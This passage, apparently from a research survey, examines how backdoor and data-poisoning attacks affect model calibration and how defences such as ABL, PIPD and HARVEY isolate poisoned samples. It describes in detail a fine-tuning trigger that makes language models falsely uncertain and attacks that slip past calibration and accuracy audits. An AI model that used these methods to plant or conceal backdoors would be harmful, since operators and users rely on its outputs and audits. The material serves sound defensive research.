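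ECE can also miss such a shift because it pools predictions of different classes. In the two-class example, suppose one wide bin holds equal numbers of the inputs with confidences of 0.87 and 0.92. Their average confidence is 0.897 and their accuracy is 0.90, so the bin looks almost perfectly calibrated. Computing calibration separately for each predicted class would reveal the problem.

The clean test loss isn't much more sensitive. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, analyse a linear model that starts at the minimum of its clean loss and then acquires a backdoor. If ε_i is the resulting change in the logit of class i, the clean loss rises by approximately the average of

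Σ_{i,j} p_i p_j (ε_i − ε_j)² / 4

The formula includes only the squares of the changes, so small changes add little to the loss. For the inputs whose confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.87, it gives an increase of about 0.004 from a loss of 0.325.

### What researchers have measured

There is plenty of evidence on clean accuracy. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested several kinds of classifier and found that poisoning changed clean accuracy on MNIST by at most 1.15 percentage points. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the largest loss was 3.3 points, for a linear classifier with 20% of its training data poisoned. In every case, the attacks succeeded on at least 96.7% of triggered images. For text classifiers, *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) found clean accuracy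 near 0.90 on all three data sets at every poisoning rate from 0.5% to 10%. After experiments that included 180 training runs comparing triggers and architectures, Truong and colleagues concluded that performance alone is a poor guide to whether a model is poisoned.

A backdoor does sometimes reduce accuracy on clean inputs. In *Confidence Matters*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, BadNets reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than a percentage point, but an attack called SIG reduced it from 84% to 77% on a 16-class subset of ImageNet. After a loss like that, the model's confidence has to fall by about as much for its overall calibration to stay the same.

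With BadNets on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy stayed roughly as stable as the clean confidence described earlier. This is mildly reassuring, but it does not measure calibration, because the accuracy figures come from test images in all classes and the confidence figures from training images in one. For the same reason, the gap between the test accuracy of 85% and the mean confidence of 0.92 is not a measure of overconfidence.

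Measurements on individual inputs are less reassuring. Zhang and colleagues took a clean 34-layer network with 94.72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and added a BadNets backdoor by training it further with only 640 images. Accuracy fell to 93.58%, and the attack succeeded 97.63% of the time. The squared differences between the two models' probabilities on each clean image, summed over the classes, averaged 0.011. Moving about 7 percentage points of probability from one class to another on every image would give the same average, though the actual changes were probably less even, with large changes on a few images. The models also differed in which images they classified correctly, with a correlation of 0.697.

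So clean probabilities can change substantially while accuracy falls by about one point. This change could make calibration better or worse. Many networks are already overconfident, so a backdoor that slightly lowered their confidence on clean inputs could even improve their ECE. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the backdoor from that of further training on a small set of images, which would presumably have changed some predictions without any trigger.

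An attacker who controls training can limit how much a backdoor changes the model's outputs on clean inputs. Zhang and colleagues propose penalizing the squared difference between the original and backdoored models' logits on clean data, and they report that this makes the two models' outputs more consistent.

Few studies directly compare the calibration of clean and backdoored models. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* does so for models that make predictions from electronic health records, where the trigger is a pattern of missing values. The researchers drew calibration curves on clean test data for models trained with and without poisoning, and reported no noticeable change. The poisoning rate was 5% for attacks that cause false alarms and 2% for attacks that cause missed detections.

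The comparison for the missed-detection attack used a lower rate, so it leaves out 5%, the rate at which the attack worsened the models' ability to separate positive from negative cases on clean data. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of positive cases, which made up only 13.5% of the training data for predicting mortality. It is also hard to know how far a result on tabular health records carries over to deep image classifiers.

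In *Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, a paper on language models, Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026) report ECE and corrupt training labels, but they assign the wrong labels at random, with no trigger, so their results aren't evidence about backdoors. The results do show that calibration can get worse while accuracy improves. In an experiment with no corrupted labels, clipping, which caps the influence of each sample on a training step, raised test accuracy by about two points on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, but it also raised ECE from 0.02 to between 0.11 and 0.14. A small difference in training procedure can thus have a much larger effect on ECE than the half point in the cat example, so a fair test of backdoors has to keep the procedure fixed.

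Suitable models for such a test already exist. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) trained backdoored "twins" of clean models in order to train and test backdoor detectors. Each twin has the same architecture, settings and random seed as its original, and only the training data differs. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, there are 200 twins each for BadNets, blended and warped triggers, with poisoning rates drawn at random between 5% and 50%. Computing ECE for each pair, overall and by predicted class, would largely answer the question for heavy poisoning, but lower rates would require new models.

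The literature seems to lack a comparison of clean and backdoored models that measures ECE on clean inputs across several image attacks, poisoning rates and repeated training runs. Such a comparison would need many pairs of models. With 10,000 test images and 94% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy alone is about 0.24 percentage points, so one pair would be weak evidence for a half-point effect. The comparison would also need pairs of clean models trained with different seeds, to show how much ECE varies without poisoning.

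### Triggered inputs in a stream of clean ones

A simpler reason a deployed model can look well calibrated is that triggered inputs are rare. Suppose its confidence is 0.99 on every input, triggered or clean, and it classifies 99% of clean inputs correctly. An attacker adds the trigger to 1% of the traffic, and the model gets all of those inputs wrong. Overall accuracy is then 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.980. The overall gap between confidence and accuracy grows from zero to about one point, although on the triggered inputs it is 99 points.

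A monitor that tracks only average confidence would show no change. One that checks a random sample of 1,000 inputs against their true labels would find, on average, about 20 errors instead of the usual 10. That may be enough to raise suspicion, but a week of blurry photographs could cause the same increase.

Splitting confidence and accuracy by predicted class makes the gap much easier to detect, though it still requires true labels. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and all the triggered inputs come from outside the target class. The target class then receives about 10.9% of all predictions, and nearly one in ten of those is for a triggered input. Accuracy across the class's predictions is 0.90 and confidence is 0.99, a gap of 9 points, compared with 1 point across all classes.

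### Temperature scaling on clean data

An operator might recalibrate the model by temperature scaling on clean validation data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends this method where miscalibration is uniform, and notes that separate temperatures may be necessary where it varies by class or region of the input space. A single temperature could therefore correct the model if the backdoor made it equally overconfident on all clean inputs. It could not cleanly correct underconfidence on cats alone, because a temperature low enough to raise the model's confidence on cats would make it overconfident on the nine well-calibrated classes.

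A single temperature also cannot undo a shift towards the target class. It only scales the difference between two logits, so it cannot add 0.3 back to it. Platt scaling could, because for two classes it fits an added constant as well as a multiplier.

Temperature scaling does not change any predicted class, so the backdoor's attack success rate stays the same. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts hostile instructions into a language model's input. For one detector, a temperature of about 2 cut ECE from 0.0114 to 0.0052 but did not change the rate of false alarms on difficult harmless inputs.

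If poisoning left a model uniformly miscalibrated on clean inputs, a seller could hide this by fitting a temperature before delivery, and the buyer would measure a normal ECE on clean inputs. The correction would not carry over to triggered inputs. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) supports expecting calibration to hold for new data from the same distribution as the validation data, but triggered inputs come from a different one. In a two-class model, a temperature of 2 reduces the confidence of a triggered input with a margin of 12 from 0.99999 to 0.9975, still for the wrong class.

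## Can poisoning make bad calibration its goal?

Yes, an attacker can train a model to give wrong confidence scores while leaving its answers mostly unchanged. The calibration shifts in the last section were side effects of backdoors meant to cause misclassification, but here the miscalibration is the intended harm. Operators may not notice it because they check accuracy far more often than calibration.

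### A trigger that makes a language model unsure

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, planted such a backdoor in language models that answer multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned each model on 2,000 questions, half of them with a trigger, using the model's own answers, which they had recorded beforehand, as the labels. Every question had six options, including "I don't know" and "none of the above".

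The fine-tuning loss has two terms:

λ · KL(U ‖ P) − ln p_y

Here P is the model's probabilities for the options, U gives every option the same probability, y is the recorded answer, and λ sets the balance. The KL divergence measures how far P is from U, so on triggered questions the first term pulls the probabilities towards uniform. The second is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which keeps the recorded answer on top. If both terms apply to a triggered question, the loss is lowest when

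p_y = (1 + λ/6) / (1 + λ)

and the other five options share the rest equally. With λ = 10, for example, the recorded answer gets 0.24 and each of the others 0.15. The entropy is then 2.56 bits, just under the six-option maximum of 2.58. (In their code, the researchers merged the two terms into one target distribution, uniform except for a slightly higher probability on the correct answer.)

This trigger causes underconfidence, whereas backdoor triggers usually cause overconfidence. A model that answered 71% of triggered questions correctly with a confidence of 0.24 would have an ECE of 0.47 on them. A detector that looks for unusually confident answers would flag none of the triggered questions.

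The researchers tried three triggers: a short string before the final "Answer:", the phrase "The answer is" in place of "Answer:", and a prompt rewritten in Shakespearean style.

| Model | Success rate (string / wording / style) | Accuracy without and with the string |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% / 100% / 100% | 62.6%, 64.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% / 100% / 100% | 60.0%, 53.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% / 100% / 100% | 74.6%, 63.4% |
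| Yi 34B | 97.2% / 96.4% / 93.6% | 73.8%, 76.8% |

"Success" here means any rise in uncertainty. Zeng and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy and by how many answers the model had to list to include the right one with a chosen probability, and they reported the lower of the two success rates. An attack could succeed on both measures even if it changed the model's answer. With the string trigger, Mistral lost 11 points of accuracy and Qwen2 nearly 7, so some of their answers must have changed. The other two triggers moved accuracy by at most 2 points in any model, which fits the stated aim much better.

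The researchers checked that accuracy on clean prompts stayed very close to the original model's. That check doesn't cover calibration, which may not have been preserved, because cross-entropy training on a model's own answers rewards certainty even when those answers are wrong.

The backdoor also worked on medical exam questions with four options, though its success rate in Mistral dropped to 57.2%. Most attempts to remove it failed. Further fine-tuning of Mistral on 2,000 clean questions left the success rate at 100%, and deleting the 20% of weights closest to zero reduced it to 76.8%.

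### Miscalibration without a trigger

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the clients, each client trains it briefly on its own data, and the server combines the results. *Temperature Scaling Attack Disrupting Model Confidence in Federated Learning* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how malicious clients can distort the shared model's confidence.

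A malicious client divides the logits by a temperature τ in its training loss and multiplies its learning rate by τ. Everyone who later uses the model applies softmax without a temperature. The temperature divides the cross-entropy derivative described earlier by τ and also changes the probabilities p_k in it. The higher learning rate cancels the division by τ, which keeps the client's updates close to normal size. Without the learning-rate change, the updates drift away from those of honest clients as local training continues.

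The cancellation can't be complete, or the attack would do nothing. The clients still differ in p_k. Take a correct two-class prediction with a margin of 4. An honest client computes a confidence of 0.982, which leaves an error of 0.018. With τ = 5, a malicious client computes 0.69, which leaves an error of 0.31, so it pushes the margin wider about 17 times as hard. With τ = 0.2, it computes a confidence of almost exactly 1 and hardly pushes at all. At a margin of zero, both clients push equally hard.

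A training temperature above 1 therefore produces overconfidence, the opposite of its effect when applied after training. Lee and colleagues also prove a standard convergence bound for coupled training. The bound limits the average size of the gradients, but models with very different confidence can satisfy it.

Their main experiments used 50 clients, of which the server sampled five per round. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE, in percent:

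| Data set | τ = 1 (no attack) | τ = 5 | τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.6, 3.1 | 91.1, 5.0 | 91.4, 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.6, 1.6 | 67.6, 13.5 | 68.3, 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.2, 15.6 | 37.6, 38.2 | 35.4, 11.6 |

In the headline result, expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-100 rose by 145%, from 15.59% to 38.19%, while accuracy rose by less than 2 points. The percentage increase depends heavily on the starting error. On CIFAR-10, ECE rose by fewer points but ended up more than eight times as large as it began. The CIFAR-100 network was already overconfident, so an attack designed to lower its confidence improved its calibration, with an ECE of 7.9% at τ = 0.25. The models were also weak, and the CIFAR-100 network classified little more than a third of its test images correctly.

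The attack passed several audits that catch cruder poisoning:

- Accuracy from round to round almost coincided with that of honest training.
- After ten local steps, malicious updates had a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.99 with honest ones, where 1 means the same direction. Updates from clients that added noise or shifted the labels reached at most 0.31.
- The attacked models' logits and internal representations were about as similar to an honest model's as those of two honest models trained with different random seeds.

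Aggregation rules designed to resist malicious clients did not stop the attack either. FoolsGold and MultiKrum reduced accuracy to below about 50% without preventing the confidence shift. FLTrust preserved accuracy better and reduced the overconfidence, but the underconfidence remained. Temperature scaling on up to 500 validation samples was the best repair, though it did not consistently restore normal calibration. The attack is limited because accuracy starts to fall at temperatures above about 10.

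This attack has no trigger, so it is not strictly a backdoor, and it harms every user of the model on clean inputs. It is also easier to detect, because anyone with a representative set of labelled clean data can measure the ECE and see the shift. The backdoor of Zeng and colleagues would stay hidden from a defender who didn't know its trigger. Detection is harder in federated learning, where each client has little data, which is unrepresentative, and the server may have none.

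### Systems that defer to a person

Many systems act on a model's answer when its confidence is high and otherwise abstain or refer the case to a person. Overconfidence therefore lets errors through without review, and underconfidence gives reviewers more cases than they can handle.

Lee and colleagues tested this with a heart-rhythm classifier that sent predictions with a confidence below 0.9 for review. With τ = 5, the number of wrong predictions that were not sent for review rose from 250 to 1,812. With τ = 0.2, the number of correct predictions sent for review rose from 1,647 to 8,465.

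An attacker's goal may be the needless reviews themselves. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied systems that abstain unless they can prove that no small change to the input would alter the prediction. They added 1% of triggered images with random labels to the training data, so that the network could not learn a stable answer for the trigger. In an ordinarily trained digit classifier, the share of triggered images whose predictions could be proved stable against changes of up to 0.02 per pixel (on a scale of 0 to 1) fell from 88% to 16%, while the share for clean images hardly changed. Accuracy on triggered images also fell, from 98% to 29%, but an attacker who controls training can restore it with an extra loss term.

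Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a model to classify an input. At that ratio, deferring 1% of inputs to a person raises the average time per input to about 11 times the model's own, and deferring half raises it to about 501 times.

The attacker could also be the model's owner. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) imagine a lender that labels unwanted applicants "uncertain" and sends them through a burdensome review instead of rejecting them openly. They fine-tuned a loan-repayment model toward a confidence of 0.6 for applicants under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan. The model classified 94% of these applicants correctly, the same as before fine-tuning. These applicants made up only 2% of the data, and the overall ECE rose from 0.009 to 0.029. In the confidence bin that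 contained most of them, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.11.

The proposed remedy is an audit of calibration in each bin, with a cryptographic proof that the reported confidences come from the deployed model. The audit works only if the auditor's data include enough people from the affected group.

People are vulnerable to false confidence too. Obadinma and colleagues cite user studies in which people relied more on a system when its confidence was high, and trusted it less after a few confidently wrong answers.

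### Conformal prediction

Some systems return a set of plausible labels instead of relying on a single confidence figure. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the true label with a chosen probability, say 90%. The usual method sets aside calibration examples that the classifier did not train on and records the probability the classifier assigns to each example's true label. With 999 examples and a 90% target, the 100th smallest of these probabilities becomes the cutoff. The set for a new input contains every label whose probability is at least that high.

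The guarantee requires the new example to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. The score of the new example's true label is then equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks (ignoring ties), so it falls below the threshold one time in ten. This holds for any classifier, although a poor one gives larger sets.

Poisoning the calibration data breaks the guarantee directly. If an attacker replaces 50 of the 100 lowest-scoring examples with ones that score close to 1, the threshold rises to what was the 150th smallest score, and coverage on clean inputs drops to 85%. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) analyses this kind of shift and restores the guarantee by setting the threshold low enough for the worst case, assuming a limit on how many examples are altered. Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Certifiably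 Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* that coverage in federated learning can approach the desired level despite malicious clients.

An attacker can also lower the threshold. If 100 of the 999 examples had wrong labels that the classifier gave zero probability, the threshold would be zero and every set would contain every label. This would still satisfy the guarantee but make the sets useless.

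Poisoned training data affects conformal prediction less directly. In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) point out that training poisoning alone cannot break the coverage guarantee while calibration and test data remain exchangeable, because the classifier is fixed before calibration. Poisoning can break the guarantee if the attacker knows the calibration examples and makes the classifier behave differently on them than on new data. A trigger also breaks exchangeability because no clean calibration example contains it, so the guarantee doesn't cover triggered inputs.

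Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over all inputs. A 90% guarantee can hold even if the sets miss the true label for every member of a group that makes up 5% of inputs, as long as they contain it for about 95% of the rest. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) poison training data to enlarge or shrink the sets for chosen inputs. Their objective also rewards correct predictions and sets that still contain the true label, so the attack may not be detectable from accuracy or coverage. A doctor who takes a small set as a sign that a case is safe could be misled even if every predicted label is correct.

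### What partitioning secures and costs

Scholten and Günnemann limit the influence of any one example. They split the training data into separate parts, train a classifier on each, and base a label's score on the share of classifiers that vote for it. They also split the calibration data, build one prediction set from each part, and keep a label only if enough of the sets contain it. They assign each image to a part by hashing its contents, so adding or deleting an image affects only one part.

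With 22 calibration parts and 90% coverage, Scholten and Günnemann's rule keeps a label that appears in at least 18 of the 22 sets. An attacker who alters four calibration examples can affect at most four sets, so a label that appears in all 22 would still appear in at least 18 and be kept. For more than 93% of CIFAR-10 test images, they could certify that four altered examples would not remove any label from the final set. With five altered examples, they could not certify this for any image. Adding a label is harder for the attacker, and for over 87% of images they could certify that even 15 altered examples would not add one.

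Unlike the ordinary coverage guarantee, these certificates apply to individual inputs. The method is also meant to keep that guarantee on clean data. The proof sketch treats the sets as independent, although they all concern the same test input. Measured coverage was nevertheless 90.2%.

With protection against calibration poisoning, the prediction sets stayed small, averaging 0.94 labels (some sets were empty). Protection against training poisoning made them much larger. With 100 training parts, each classifier was trained on only about 500 images, and the average set grew to 3.18 labels out of ten. For just over 34% of test images, the certificate guaranteed that altering four training images could not remove labels from the set. Protection against both kinds of poisoning gave an average set of 3.41 labels, and the same guarantee held for just over 31% of test images when three training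 examples and three calibration examples were altered. On larger data sets, training on small parts also reduces accuracy.

Four altered images are very few for a poisoning attack. A 1% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 means 500.

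## Can poisoned training samples be isolated by their low loss?

Poisoned samples can often be isolated by their low loss, provided that the defender trains the network from scratch and the attacker has poisoned a fair share of the data. Low loss is much less reliable when poisoned samples are few or have correct labels, and it can fail completely when the defender starts from a network that already has useful features.

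A sample's loss is −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the sample's label. A loss of 0.01 therefore corresponds to a probability of 0.99, and a loss of 0.5 to 0.61. Sorting samples from lowest to highest loss ranks them from the highest label probability to the lowest. Anyone who controls the training can do this without clean reference data or knowledge of the trigger.

### Poisoned samples get a head start

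Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and trained a small network on each version. For every attack, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones over the first few epochs (passes through the training data). For six of the attacks, the average loss on poisoned samples was close to zero after two epochs. The network can fit the poisoned samples by learning one simple rule, while the clean classes include hard examples that take many epochs to fit. Wu and colleagues later found that a network rarely forgets a poisoned sample once it has learned it.

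Li and colleagues thought that deleting the samples with the lowest loss after a few epochs was too crude a defence. Even when the average loss of the poisoned samples is low, some can still have a high loss and escape deletion. Those few may be enough for the attack to work, since some attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned images. Training longer before deleting samples doesn't help, because after about 20 epochs many clean samples also have a low loss.

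### Anti-backdoor learning, step by step

Their defence, anti-backdoor learning (ABL), starts by widening the gap. For the first 20 epochs it replaces the usual loss ℓ with a "local gradient ascent" loss:

L_LGA = average over all samples of sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

The threshold γ is 0.5. While a sample's loss is above γ, training lowers it as usual. Once the loss drops below γ, its sign in the training objective turns negative and training raises it again. The loss of a clean sample, even an easy one, therefore tends to hover around 0.5.

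Poisoned samples are subject to the same rule, so it isn't obvious why their loss should end up far below the threshold. Li and colleagues attribute this to how quickly that loss falls. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss suggests how speed could matter. Because poisoned samples share a trigger, a step that lowers the loss on one also lowers it on the others, so they can overshoot the threshold by a long way. The push back up is proportional to 1 − p_y, which is 0.39 for a sample at the threshold but only 0.01 for one that has overshot to a probability of 0.99, so the loss on the second sample will climb back slowly.

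Five images with invented probabilities show what this does to the ranking:

| Image | p_y and loss, ordinary training | p_y and loss, with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean aeroplane on a plain sky | 0.999, 0.001 | 0.62, 0.478 |
| Horse with trigger, labelled "aeroplane" | 0.998, 0.002 | 0.98, 0.020 |
| Ship with trigger, labelled "aeroplane" | 0.995, 0.005 | 0.95, 0.051 |
| Clean frog | 0.99, 0.010 | 0.60, 0.511 |
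| Clean cat, badly lit | 0.90, 0.105 | 0.45, 0.799 |

A defender who isolates the two images with the lowest loss gets one clean and one poisoned image after ordinary training, but two poisoned images after training with the threshold.

Results on real data were similar. After 20 epochs, ABL isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10. With BadNets at a poisoning rate of 10% and ordinary training, the isolated set was only 26% poisoned on CIFAR-10 and 21% on a subset of ImageNet, but 89% on GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs. With γ at 0.5 or above, it was 100% poisoned on all three datasets.

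That still leaves 4,500 poisoned images in the other 49,500. ABL trains on the whole data set for another 60 epochs to recover clean accuracy, which also lets the network learn the backdoor thoroughly. In the last 20 epochs it unlearns the backdoor, using a "global gradient ascent" loss:

L_GGA = (average ℓ over the remaining samples) − (average ℓ over the isolated samples)

The minus sign makes training raise the loss on the isolated images, so the network learns not to give them the attacker's label. Five hundred images can outweigh 4,500 because each term is an average. Poisoned images make up one eleventh of the first average and all of the second, so if every poisoned image pulls equally hard, the second term pushes against the trigger 11 times as strongly as the first pushes towards it. When Li and colleagues instead discarded the 500 images and retrained from scratch, the attack still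 succeeded 100% of the time.

These are the 2021 results on CIFAR-10 for eight of the ten attacks they tried:

| Attack | Attack success, without and with ABL | Clean accuracy, without and with ABL |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 100%, 3.0% | 85.4%, 86.1% |
| Trojan (optimised watermark) | 100%, 3.8% | 82.1%, 87.5% |
| Blend (pattern mixed in) | 100%, 16.2% | 84.5%, 84.1% |
| Dynamic (trigger varies by image) | 100%, 18.5% | 83.9%, 85.3% |
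| SIG (faint wave, clean-label) | 99.5%, 0.1% | 84.2%, 88.3% |
| CL (distorted images, clean-label) | 99.8%, 0% | 83.4%, 89.0% |
| FC (feature collision) | 88.5%, 0.1% | 83.3%, 82.4% |
| DFST (change of style) | 99.8%, 5.3% | 82.5%, 79.8% |

The hardest of the ten attacks to stop was a composite attack, which mixes features of existing classes and still succeeded 29.8% of the time. The gains in clean accuracy look odd for a defence, and at least part of them may be unrelated to backdoors, because Li and colleagues trained the undefended models without augmentation (random cropping, flipping and so on) but used it during ABL's middle 60 epochs.

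They then raised the poisoning rate while keeping the isolated share at 1%. At a 50% poisoning rate, attack success after ABL was 5% for BadNets and between 16% and 27% for Trojan, Blend and Dynamic. At 70%, it was still 5% for BadNets but rose to 62% for Blend and 69% for Dynamic. By the same arithmetic as before, the advantage of the isolated images shrinks from 11:1 at a 10% poisoning rate to about 2:1 at 50% and 1.4:1 at 70%.

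Li and colleagues also tried isolating samples by high confidence after training with label smoothing, which sets the target probability for each sample's label below 1. This did much worse than ABL against Trojan, Blend and Dynamic, and they suspect that clean and poisoned samples had similar confidences. The smoothing may have caused this, because it trains the model toward the same confidence on both kinds of sample. With ten classes and a smoothing value of 0.4, the standard formula gives a target of 0.64 for each sample's label, whether the sample is clean or poisoned.

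### When the ranking blurs

Small BadNets patches were the exception in Wu and colleagues' loss curves. Samples poisoned with them had no lower training loss than clean samples, even though the attack worked very well on test images. Wu and colleagues suspect augmentation, which could raise the loss by sometimes removing the patch. Suppose random cropping cuts the patch out of a poisoned cat picture one time in five. The network then receives an ordinary cat picture labelled "aeroplane". If it gives that label a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Even if the loss is nearly zero the other four times, it averages 0.92, which is higher than for many clean images. ABL avoids the problem by leaving augmentation out of its first 20 epochs.

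Low poisoning rates slow the learning of the trigger. They can also leave fewer poisoned samples than the isolated set holds, so that some of the isolated samples must be clean. With 50 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, for example, at least 450 of the 500 isolated images are clean. ABL still worked at a 1% poisoning rate in Li and colleagues' own tests, cutting Blend's success rate from 99.5% to 8.6% and BadNets' from 99.5% to 3.0%.

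Results for clean-label attacks are erratic. The network can fit a correctly labelled image without the trigger, and the distortion these attacks often add makes the image harder to fit at first. Wu and colleagues ran ABL against the label-consistent attack of Turner, Tsipras and Mądry. All 500 isolated images were poisoned at a 10% poisoning rate, but none were at 5%. If these rates are shares of the whole data set, 10% means that every image in the target class was poisoned, which makes the trigger a perfect cue for the label.

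*RPP* (2026) proposes a detector for imbalanced data sets and compares it with ABL, among other methods. In one set of tests, ABL flagged 86.4% of poisoned samples for BadNets and 85.1% for SIG, but only 20.3% for the clean-label attack Sleeper Agent. For *Narcissus*, it flagged 1.8% of the poisoned samples and 2.8% of the clean ones, so picking samples at random would have done better.

Some clean samples have a low loss because they are easy to classify, and class imbalance can make a whole class easy. If 90% of a data set belongs to one class, a network that ignores its input and predicts the class frequencies already has a loss of 0.105 on that class, well under ABL's threshold. The same network has a loss of 4.6 on poisoned samples labelled as a class that makes up 1% of the data. The trigger has to reduce that loss greatly before these samples rank among those with the lowest loss.

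Networks do not always learn poisoned samples faster than clean ones. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this premise by training a three-layer classifier on top of a fixed image encoder pretrained by a third party, a common choice for people with limited computing power. With BadNets, the network learned clean and poisoned traffic signs at about the same pace. With Blend, it learned the clean ones faster. This would make sense if the encoder already separates ordinary objects well but was never trained to represent the trigger. There were no poisoned images in ABL's lowest-loss 1% (392 images) or lowest-loss 5% (1,960 images).

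### What a wrongly isolated sample costs

If the defender only deletes suspects, wrongly flagging a clean image removes one image from the training set. ABL instead trains the network to misclassify that image, which can also make it misclassify similar ones. In the experiment with 392 clean suspects, clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 46.7% under the BadNets attack, which still succeeded 64.9% of the time.

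Isolating clean images by mistake doesn't always do such severe damage. When Li and colleagues ran ABL on data with no poison, every isolated image was clean, yet accuracy fell only from 89.1% to 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.9% to 96.4% on GTSRB. Isolating a larger share of the data removes the backdoor more thoroughly but risks isolating more clean images. They found that shares below 5% worked reasonably well.

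### Refining the first guess

Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, use the loss only to make a first guess. Their method, PIPD, trains with ABL's threshold loss, then takes the lowest-loss 1% as suspects and the highest-loss 20% as a clean reference set. After that it looks inside the network for channels (groups of neurons that respond to the same feature) that the trigger activates. It gives each channel a score:

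d = (largest activation among the suspects) − (μ + 3σ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel's activations over the reference set. PIPD selects the highest-scoring channels in each layer, adds up their activations for every training sample, and splits the totals into a high group and a low group. The high group is the new estimate of the poison. The low group joins the reference set, and the procedure repeats with the original suspects. As the reference set grows, it gives a better picture of what clean images normally do, so PIPD is less likely to choose channels that merely respond to unusual clean images.

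At a 20% poisoning rate, stopping after one round left attack success at 99.8% for BadNets and 98.7% for Blend, while three rounds brought it below 1% for both.

The score uses the largest activation among the suspects because a few clean images can distort an average but have little effect on a maximum. When Chen and colleagues filled 80% of the suspect set with clean images, PIPD still found at least 99.7% of the poison in all five attacks and flagged at most 0.62% of the clean samples. But PIPD needs some poison in the suspect set. If there were none, as happened to ABL with the fixed encoder, the maximum would come from clean images and the method would have no trigger to find.

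Chen and colleagues compared PIPD with ABL on CIFAR-10, mostly at a 5% poisoning rate. Averaged over seven attacks, PIPD found 99.95% of poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean ones, while ABL found 90.64% and wrongly flagged 1.07%. With 2,500 poisoned images, PIPD would miss about one and wrongly flag about 28 clean images, while ABL would miss about 234 and wrongly flag about 508. ABL must have isolated far more than its usual 1% of the training set here, because 1% is only 500 images, a fifth of the number poisoned. PIPD did slightly worse with more poison, but it still found at least 98.5% of poisoned samples at a 30% rate.

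PIPD also unlearns more gently, raising the loss on a suspected sample only while the network still predicts that sample's label. Over nine attacks, PIPD averaged 0.43% attack success and 94.5% clean accuracy, compared with 2.7% and 89.4% for ABL.

### Loss ranking in 2025 and 2026

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, go further and deliberately train a network to be as backdoored as possible. Their method, HARVEY, has four stages:

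1. Train a network on all the data for 20 epochs and take the half with the lowest loss as suspects.
2. Train a new reference network on the suspects, and raise its loss on the other samples so that it forgets the ordinary task. Rank all the data again with this network, choose new suspects, and repeat for 20 rounds.
3. By now the reference network is so biased towards the target class that it is sure of that class's clean images too. Use the version from the first round to pick these out and return them to the clean set.
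4. Discard the remaining suspects and train a final network on everything else.

They credit part of the improvement to "reverse cross-entropy", which for a labelled sample is C(1 − p_y), with C a constant. This falls as p_y rises, as −ln p_y does, so both losses rank the samples in the same order. The advantage of reverse cross-entropy is its fixed range from 0 to C, which means a cut at C/2 always falls at a probability of 0.5. Clean accuracy dropped by 3.5 to 9.5 points when they used ordinary cross-entropy instead, but they put the cut at a loss of 5.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.007. Nearly any image that the network had begun to learn would count as poisoned, so the experiment tests the threshold more than the loss.

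HARVEY's results are nonetheless much better than ABL's. These figures are for CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning (half of the target class for the clean-label attack) and an 18-layer network:

| Attack | ABL: attack success, clean accuracy | HARVEY: attack success, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.4%, 90.7% | 0.6%, 93.3% |
| Blend | 6.6%, 87.7% | 0.6%, 93.4% |
| Clean-label | 0.8%, 79.4% | 0.5%, 93.5% |
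| WaNet (warping) | 55.8%, 88.7% | 1.2%, 93.6% |

For BadNets, HARVEY caught all 5,000 poisoned images but also discarded nearly 4,000 clean ones, so only 56% of what it discarded was poisoned. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.8% to 93.3%. False alarms do little harm when the defender has plenty of data and simply leaves the flagged images out of training.

Zhao and Wressnegger also tested an attacker who plants many copies of one clean image, which the network learns as quickly as a trigger. Under this attack, HARVEY discarded more clean data and accuracy fell by up to about 5 points, but no attack succeeded more than 2.6% of the time. The whole procedure took 0.95 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.52 hours for ordinary training.

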